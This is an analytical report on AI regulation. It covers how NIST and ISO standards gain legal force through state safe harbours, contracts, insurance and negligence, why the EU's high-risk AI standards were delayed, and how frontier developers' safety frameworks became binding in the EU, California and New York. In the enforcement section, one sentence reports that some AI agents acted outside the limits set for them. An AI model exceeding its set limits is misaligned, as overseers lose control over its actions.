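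Public.Resource.Org also litigated over access in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that it was fair use for the group to post, non-commercially, standards that agencies had incorporated into law.

### State safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. The idea is older than AI law. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a framework listed in the law, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

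The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar provision. The Act bans developing or deploying AI with certain intents, such as to unlawfully discriminate or incite self-harm, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify.

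Under the Texas law, a company that follows NIST has a defence only if it has also found the problem. A company that finds the problem through testing or a user's complaint gets the same protection without following any framework. The law therefore gives these documents less weight than it first appears to.

The Texas provision also refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. This avoids tying the law to a fixed edition, as federal incorporation does, but it lets a federal agency change the terms of a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. That could matter in practice, because in July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's risk framework.

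Colorado had planned to give the same documents a larger role. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company could show this by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. A company that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 could also raise an affirmative defence, which it would have to prove itself.

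None of this took effect, because Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original law was due to start. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the replacement removed the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. The new law relies on transparency and consumer rights. It replaces the defence with a period of 60 days for companies to fix a violation after notice from the attorney general (Byte Back, 2026). A company no longer has to follow any standard to get that protection. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge from x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

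A safe harbour protects companies that follow a standard from liability, so it matters only while that liability exists. If a state removes the underlying duty, companies no longer need the defence, and the standard loses its legal force.

### Routes without an AI statute

A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. Government buyers have already done this with software component lists. An older example is the Pentagon, which requires many contractors to implement NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements, and to report a score between −203 and 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104, but a consultant later put the true figure at −142. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover triple damages from those who knowingly overcharge or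 deceive it.

This company lost millions of dollars over a NIST document, although NIST has no power to fine anyone. The contract created the duty, NIST's list defined it precisely, and a fraud statute unrelated to cybersecurity made it enforceable. Private buyers can also require a certificate or a test, but they usually must rely on ordinary remedies such as damages or ending the contract.

Insurers can make cover depend on meeting a standard, or ask about it on the application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor login, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. AI insurance could work the same way, but some insurers would rather not sell it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer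 that excludes the risk has little reason to care which standard its customer follows.

Standards also influence negligence cases, in which courts decide whether someone took reasonable care. A court may treat departure from a widely used standard as evidence of carelessness, and compliance as evidence of care, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most other tugs had none either. An AI developer could likewise be held liable despite following its industry's usual practice. However, the injured person has to show that the carelessness caused the harm, which can be very difficult with a complicated model.

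The EU has made some of these claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Violating a safety requirement of the AI Act would probably trigger this presumption, but departing from a harmonised standard would not, because the standard isn't mandatory.

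Finally, a company can bind itself by publicly claiming to meet a standard, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when testing found 53 percent accuracy on general writing. Workado accepted an order to stop making claims without evidence. A first offence often leads to an order like this without a fine, but breaking the order can lead to a large one. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier order. Some newer laws go further and require developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

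The routes compare as follows on the three measures of a binding rule.

| Route | Who gives the standard its force | Legal duty to follow it | Precision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | Commission | None; the duty is to meet the AI Act | Usually adds detail to the Act | Regulators enforce the Act |
| EU common specifications | Commission, with a vote of member states | None, but a company must justify departing from them | Depends on the Commission's text | Regulators enforce the Act |
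| US incorporation by reference | Federal agency | Full | One fixed edition | Agency and courts |
| Texas safe harbour | State legislature | None | Low, because "substantial" compliance is enough | Attorney general enforces the bans |
| Contract or procurement | Buyer and seller | Full, between the parties | As high as the parties choose | The parties; fraud law for some public contracts |
| Insurance | Insurer | Only as a condition of cover | Depends on the policy and application form | Insurer refuses to pay or cancels |
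| Negligence | Judge or jury, after harm | None | The court supplies what is missing | Injured person sues |
| Public promise | The company that makes it | Not to deceive | As high as the promise | Consumer protection agencies |

### One test by three routes

A hypothetical requirement applies to software that recommends which job applicants to interview. Before each release, the provider must run the software on 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. The software passes if it makes the same recommendation for both applications in at least 980 pairs. A provider with worldwide turnover of 1 billion euros skips the test and releases an update. Someone later runs the test, and the software gives matching recommendations in only 930 pairs.

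Suppose first that the test is in a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited. If the provider skips it, it loses the presumption of conformity for whatever that part of the standard covers. It faces no penalty yet, and may never face one if it has other good evidence that the software meets the Act. If it doesn't, a regulator can order it to fix or withdraw the software and can fine it. The maximum fine for this kind of breach is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is 30 million for this provider. For a small mid-sized company with turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum is 3 million, because the European Union extended the "whichever is lower" rule to such companies in 2026. None of this applies to hiring software before 2 December 2027.

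Even if NIST puts the test in the profile that the Texas law refers to, skipping it is still not a violation. The attorney general would have to prove that the provider intended to discriminate, and an unequal effect alone is not enough. A provider whose software favours men by accident therefore pays no penalty under this Act, though other discrimination law still applies.

If a manager had deliberately built the software to shortlist fewer women, the provider would first get 60 days to fix the problem. After that, it would face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. If the provider claimed the safe harbour based on an internal review, it would have to argue that it complied substantially with the profile despite skipping this test, and the Act does not define "substantially".

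A provider can promise in a contract that each release of its software will pass the test. Suppose the customer is an employer that pays $600,000 a year, and the contract sets damages of $50,000 for each release without a passing result and lets the employer leave after two. To collect damages, the employer only has to show that a release has no passing result. It doesn't have to prove intent or harm.

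The contract has a far lower maximum cost than the other route that makes a provider pay for accidental bias, but the provider is much more likely to have to pay something under it. Its weakness is that only the employer can enforce it. The employer might prefer cheap software to a lawsuit, and applicants the software rejected would usually have no claim under the contract.

### A text precise enough to check

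The invented test works in all these settings because anyone with the software and the applications can check whether the count reaches 980. If the text had asked for "appropriate measures to identify bias", the regulator, the attorney general and the employer would each have had to argue about what was appropriate.

Under the European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. As a management standard, EN 18286 does not fit the last criterion well. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it also found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were.

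Vague standards are also hard to enforce through the other routes. The FTC could act against Workado because the company claimed a specific accuracy figure, 98 percent. It would have had little basis for acting on a promise to take accuracy seriously. The Pentagon could show that MORSECORP's score was wrong because NIST's list has 110 items to check. NIST's AI framework has no comparable list, so it is hard to show that a company claiming to follow it does not. Shook, Hardy & Bacon described Colorado's repeal as removing "vague standards".

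Courts can enforce a vague rule, as they do with negligence and the Sherman Act, but judges then decide most of what the rule requires, usually after the harm has occurred. A legislature can make a technical standard binding with a single clause that requires compliance and sets a fine, but it cannot supply a test that experts haven't agreed on, and many of the tests needed for AI do not exist yet.

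## Why did the EU's rules for high-risk AI wait for standards?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. Standard-setting appears to have delayed a binding rule here, but fragmentation doesn't clearly explain why, because the EU had asked a single committee to write all of the standards.

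### Two missed deadlines

The Commission's first request, in May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver standards in ten areas, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, so JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee, had about nine months to finish the standards once the text was final. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

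In February 2025, two months before the deadline, Commission officials reviewed every draft. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, apart from the level of detail, the main problems were the structure and scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The fit matters because a provider that identifies a risk under one standard will need others, on data, accuracy or human oversight, to deal with it, and different working groups were writing them. In December 2025 a JTC 21 task group still expected inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the groups' texts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

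The April deadline passed without a finished standard. In that month's newsletter, ETUC said it expected drafts to go out for public consultation one after another over the summer, but the first did not go out until October.

The Commission issued its replacement request on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August, 69 days later. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, so the plan was due about a week before all the work. They also had to report on progress every three months, although the deadline was less than three months away. Probably no one expected the standards by then. In September, three weeks after the deadline, the JTC 21 secretariat briefed national officials. Its slides, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave the deadline as August 2026, although the signed decision set it for August 2025.

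### The October 2025 shortcut

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, stepped in that autumn. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the public comments on the requested standards. At a meeting on 14–16 October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they decided that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If the national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

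Some experts in the working groups protested, and ETUC reports that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. The charge that the shortcut damaged consensus has some merit. Consensus requires an effort to settle objections, but under the shortcut, comments from the public enquiry would not be addressed until the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a standard with a gap that a consumer group had already pointed out. The working groups would also lose much of their control over the wording, because they would receive a nearly finished text.

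CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that they had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. National members could also still reject a draft at the enquiry stage. The measures were a defensible way to save time, but a year later they had saved little. The working group on EN 18286, the quality management standard, agreed its text unanimously by the ordinary method on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. The standard later went through a formal vote as well. In October 2026 it was still the only requested standard that CEN and CENELEC had published.

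### Why the ISO standard would not do

EN 18286 might not have been necessary if the Commission had accepted ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. European standards bodies often adopt ISO texts whole, under agreements made for that purpose. In its request for standards for the AI Act, the Commission allowed this only if the ISO text was compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements.

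The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 failed this test for Article 17, which requires a quality management system. It failed because the two texts define risk differently and their management systems have different aims. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue objectives it sets for itself, whereas the system under Article 17 is meant to ensure that a provider's high-risk AI complies with the Act, whatever the provider's own objectives.

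Suppose a company sells software for screening job applicants, and an update makes it reject more qualified people over 50. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would have to assess the effect on those applicants, but it would set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. If fixing the problem is expensive and no customer has complained, the company might decide to leave it unfixed. But under Article 17, if the software breaches the Act's requirements, the company has to correct it even when the correction costs more than the company expects to lose otherwise.

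CEN and CENELEC went ahead with ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard anyway. The draft was out for enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, overlapping with the enquiry on EN 18286. This is a small example of the confusion that critics of fragmentation worry about, since a company could carefully follow a European standard on AI management and still get no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

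### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The duties would apply after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to readiness and made the two outer limits the fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This gave companies the longest delay possible under the Commission's proposal, but it also removed a bad incentive. Some members of JTC 21 work for companies the law will regulate, and under the original link, slower work by the committee would have delayed the law, up to the outer limit. Now a late standard will delay the law only if the legislature amends the Act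 again.

Sources give different dates for the amendment's adoption. The European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026 for both the Parliament and the Council. The legislative text from the Council of the EU gives 16 June for the Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision, so the briefing probably has the wrong month. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

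The second recital of *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement both to late standards and to the late creation of national systems for governance and conformity assessment, which were the member states' responsibility. The Commission was also late. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law-firm article, notes that these were still in draft and out for consultation until 23 June, less than six weeks before the original start date. So even if JTC 21 had delivered all the standards in April 2025, many companies would have reached the summer of 2026 without final guidance on whether the rules applied to them.

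### One standard out of ten areas

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard applies to providers of high-risk AI in any sector. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, so CEN-CENELEC overstated its effect in announcing that "this standard changes everything". The requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, are in Articles 9 to 15, and no cited standard covers them.

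The other requested standards were all still in development in October 2026. The table shows where each stood in December 2025, when ETUC reported on them. Most of the draft numbers come from a list that Luxembourg's standards authority published in July 2026 (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Requested area | Main draft | Position in December 2025 |
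|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Group completing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider the text |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, alongside ISO/IEC 24970 | European enquiry planned for January 2026; ISO enquiry under way |
| Transparency for users | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for January 2026, in one document with logging |
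| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Enquiry planned for January 2026, in the same document |
| Accuracy and robustness (two areas) | Then prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Redrafting after the Commission found faults |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In enquiry; since published and cited |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |

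Logging, transparency and human oversight shared one document in December 2025, but by July 2026 the committee had split them into separate ones. The July list has no general standard on accuracy and robustness, although it includes narrower projects, such as one on evaluating computer vision. The general standard may be in progress but unlisted, because the list covers only the committee's main projects. Still, the committee was dividing up its documents three years after the request, so it is unlikely to be close to finishing them.

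### Why were the drafts late?

Overlap with ISO does not appear to be the main reason the European standards were late, though that explanation would most help the case against fragmentation. If overlap were the main cause, the drafts most entangled with ISO's work should have been the most delayed, and the record shows nearly the opposite. The logging draft, on which ISO took the lead, was among the furthest along in December 2025. The risk management draft was well behind, even though JTC 21 had declined to develop it jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC reported in September 2024. EN 18286, which Europe had to write because the ISO text was unsuitable, was the first to be finished.

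ISO may also have slowed JTC 21 less directly, by competing for experts. The Luxembourg list has 48 standards in development at SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and 35 at JTC 21, and many of the same experts could contribute to both. At a meeting in November 2025, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. But some of the strain on JTC 21's experts came from its own projects. In 2026 it published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which isn't among the ten requested areas, while most of the requested standards were unfinished. The boards' freeze on new projects suggests they also saw this as a problem.

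The timing of the request explains much more of the delay. Drafters spent 14 months working from a proposal that the legislature was still changing. The early work was not wasted, because the Commission wrote in 2025 that the scope and technical content of the standards should stay the same in the new request. But nobody could settle the details without the final articles. Counted from the Act's publication in July 2024, EN 18286 took 24 months, which is within ISO's normal range. The April 2025 deadline was therefore unrealistic almost from the moment the law was final. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the other drafts had the same late start and were still unfinished in October 2026.

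Technical difficulty more easily explains the difference between EN 18286 and the rest. Quality management is an old subject, and the drafters of EN 18286 could draw on other management standards. There is much less agreement on how to measure whether a dataset is representative or a system is robust. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standards, lists several reasons: AI systems can behave randomly, they depend on their data, methods of evaluating them are immature, and they change over their life cycle. Galisai also points out that an AI system is usually one component of something larger. A standard for all sectors can therefore specify what a provider must do and what evidence it must keep, but the thresholds have to come from each sector.

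The Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria where applicable, and its reviewers criticised the level of detail in the drafts. But the requested standards were mostly meant to apply across all sectors. An error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts job applications could be unacceptable in software that controls a surgical device, so a standard covering both can hardly set a single limit. A standard general enough to suit all its users will therefore tend to be too vague for the reviewers.

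Technical difficulty also does not explain every case. Risk management is largely a matter of process, like quality management, but its text attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. Here the secretariat's explanation is more convincing. Its September 2025 slides list the complexity of the standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts new to drafting standards. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting. A committee can easily have too many members and too few who know both AI and standards, so the shortage of experts that the Commission cites is compatible with the many newcomers that the secretariat cites. The boards' remedy, a small group of people already active in the work, fits this explanation.

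Lobbying is the hardest explanation to test. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked in a public letter for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November. The letter may well have influenced that decision, but it cannot explain delays that CEN and CENELEC had reported in September 2024. Companies could also have slowed the drafting from inside the committee, where outsiders would struggle to tell obstruction from sincere objection. The unanimous vote on EN 18286 shows that they did not obstruct everything, but it is weak evidence about whether they obstructed the standards that could force a company to change its product.

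The drafts were therefore most likely late because the science was immature and a large, inexperienced committee was trying to reach consensus. The request for standards also came before the law was final, which made the delay worse.

### Why did late standards hold up the law?

Late standards do not have to delay a law, but they delayed this one because the EU had made a single committee, JTC 21, the only source of the standards that companies were counting on. NIST and ISO had texts of their own, but following them did not give a company a presumption of conformity. No other committee was working on the same request, so the EU had no substitute when JTC 21 fell behind.

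This is close to the opposite of fragmentation, and it explains better than the other accounts how a drafting problem became a legal one. It gives limited support to the argument that having several rule-writers is useful because one can carry on when another stalls. A second European committee would have needed the same scarce experts and faced the same unsolved measurement problems. It might have produced another late draft, or a rival text that left the Commission to choose between the two.

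Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself as an alternative to standards, but not if it expects a suitable standard within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines but were promising their standards by the end of 2026. The Commission could have argued that this was too late for duties that started in August, but that was open to dispute.

The Commission's stated reason was mostly one of policy. It told the Ombudsman that it valued standardisation for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and that it remained committed to supporting JTC 21. It would reconsider common specifications if it judged the finished standards inadequate. Under this approach, it would not step in just because a standard was late, although Article 41 covers late standards as well as inadequate ones.

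There was probably also a practical reason. The Commission had enough staff to criticise the drafts, but writing specifications on bias, robustness and cybersecurity is a much bigger job. After more than two years, 200 people had not agreed on how to measure these things, so officials could have produced a text sooner only by deciding the disputed points themselves. Companies would then have spent money complying with a temporary text.

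The Commission has instead tried to support the existing route. According to its FAQ, it has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI standards, and such grants can pay for outside experts where the committee lacks them. A separate EU programme has spent over 7 million euros on more than 900 experts in digital standards, or roughly 8,000 euros each. The Commission also decided to assess each requested AI standard before public enquiry, so that drafters learn of a fatal fault earlier. It sent back the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 after such an assessment. The check adds a step, but that is better than finding out after publication that the Commission will not cite the standard.

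On 6 October 2026, eight days before it cited EN 18286, the Commission proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting. Going by the AI case, a useful reform would make the Commission wait for a law's final text before setting deadlines for standards, and would specify what happens when a committee misses one. The reform will come too late to help much with the current AI standards. The Digital Omnibus, which was quick for EU legislation, took eight months from proposal to publication. At that speed, the reform would become law in June 2027, six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

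### Could the duties have applied without standards?

There is a good argument that the EU did not need to wait. The Act sets out the duties, and a company that tests its hiring software, documents the results and fixes the problems it finds can comply with them without a harmonised standard. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, began to apply in 2018 without harmonised standards that gave a presumption of conformity, and companies and regulators worked out many of the details afterwards.

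The AI Act's own duties for general-purpose models are an even closer example. They have applied since August 2025, although the Commission had not even requested standards for them by October 2026. Providers could use a voluntary code of practice instead, and the Commission could not fine them for the first year. The EU could have treated high-risk systems the same way, by starting the duties in August 2026 and holding back fines until companies had guidance. People rejected by an algorithm for a job or a loan would then have had some protection 16 months sooner.

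One argument for waiting is that high-risk systems come from many companies, including small firms without a legal department, while general-purpose models come from a fairly small number, many of them large. Without standards, each firm would have to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and authorities in 27 countries could each disagree with it. Some firms would overspend on consultants, others would do very little, and a few might have to redo the work when the standards came out. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that part of the reasoning behind the delay was that companies should have the standards, specifications and guidelines before the requirements apply.

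The argument for waiting is quite strong for AI in regulated products. Without harmonised standards, manufacturers that could otherwise assess their own products have to pay an outside assessor. The national assessment systems were also late, so some manufacturers might have been unable to sell a safe product because nobody was available to check it.

The case for waiting is weaker for hiring and credit scoring. Providers of these systems assess themselves under the Act whether or not a standard exists, so a missing standard makes compliance less certain but doesn't prevent it. Yet these uses got the longer postponement, 16 months rather than the 12 given to products, mainly because their original date came first. A more careful amendment could have delayed the duties where companies needed a standard to reach the market, and delayed only the fines where they didn't.

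By fixing the dates, the legislature has in effect accepted that the duties can apply without standards, but only later. EN 18286 took exactly a year from the working group's agreement on a draft to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard needs an agreed draft by 2 December 2026 to be cited on the day the hiring rules start, and companies would want the standard well before then. Skipping the formal vote might save a month or two. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to renew it for any standard still unfinished then.

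## How did companies' own safety frameworks enter the law?

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, although no committee had written a standard for them. The safety frameworks that several developers had already published offered other material to work from. Over the following months, the EU, California and New York each turned this practice into something a regulator could check. All three left developers to decide most of what a framework contains, including how much risk is acceptable.

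### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic also pledged to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models' risk from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, days before an AI summit in Seoul.

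At that summit the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including Meta, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and to do so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

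The promise was demanding, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could penalise it for missing the deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had signed the commitments, but the other 8 signatories had not published one.

Companies could also loosen a framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

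The Frontier Model Forum has helped make the frameworks more alike. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on what a framework should contain and how to assess a model's capabilities. These reports are not binding, but later rules gave them some legal relevance. California and New York require large developers to describe how they incorporate the industry's consensus best practices, and the EU's Code of Practice defines "best practice" by what providers of the most advanced models accept. A developer accused of carelessness could cite a Forum report in its defence, and a regulator could ask why the developer had done less than the report recommends.

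The Forum's output may also have hurt the formal standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi found that few companies adopt international AI standards, which their interviewees attributed partly to overlapping documents from consortia and government institutes.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice explains how to do this, which the Act mostly leaves open. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. They took about nine months, whereas the Commission cited the first AI Act standard in the Official Journal about 41 months after it first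 requested standards. The experts did not need a vote by a standards body's members to approve the text.

The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, begins with a framework much like the companies' own. A signatory must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each, it works through these steps:

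1. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
3. It adds a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk and assess the model again before going ahead.
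5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). That is weaker than a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards but had not requested any such standards for these models by October 2026. A signatory therefore benefits mainly from how the Commission treats it. The Commission has said it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect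 smaller fines.

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. These companies are still subject to the AI Act if they offer such models in the EU.

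### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published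 a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information in its answer risks a fine.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. AI agents, including some from OpenAI, had recently acted outside the limits set for them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a recall is the Act's strongest remedy and that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

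The Commission was using its powers within weeks, though the reported enforcement still consists of questions and warnings. Requests for information can lead to a formal investigation, but they don't show whether the Commission would take a popular model off the market.

### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", the developers of such models whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

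A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors, among other things. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries could reveal dangers in a model the developer has not released.

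New York enacted its own law and then amended it to nearly match California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced most of the text with California's. It also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

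New York did add some provisions. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law and charges large developers for the office's costs. Every two years, developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners. The office can also make rules, including new reporting requirements, without new legislation.

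Both states require smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about their models and to report serious incidents. But the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must therefore report a serious incident, but faces no penalty under these provisions if it doesn't.

### What the developer still decides

Both state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, making those frameworks legally binding and enforceable for the first time. But the developer still writes most of the specific requirements, because the law lists the subjects and the developer chooses what to promise on each.

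Once companies' safety promises are enforceable, companies have a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words. For example, suppose one developer's framework forbids releasing a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon, while a second developer's framework forbids release only if the model can design a new pathogen without any help. Both describe their thresholds, as the law requires. If each releases a model that crosses the first threshold but not the second, California's attorney general can sue only the first developer, which made the stricter promise. Publishing the frameworks reduces the incentive to weaken them, because customers, journalists and employees can compare them, but it may not be enough.

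The Code gives developers less freedom. It names the four risks, requires measurable tiers, and requires a framework that is at least "state of the art". Signatories still set the tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, but they must justify both to the AI Office.

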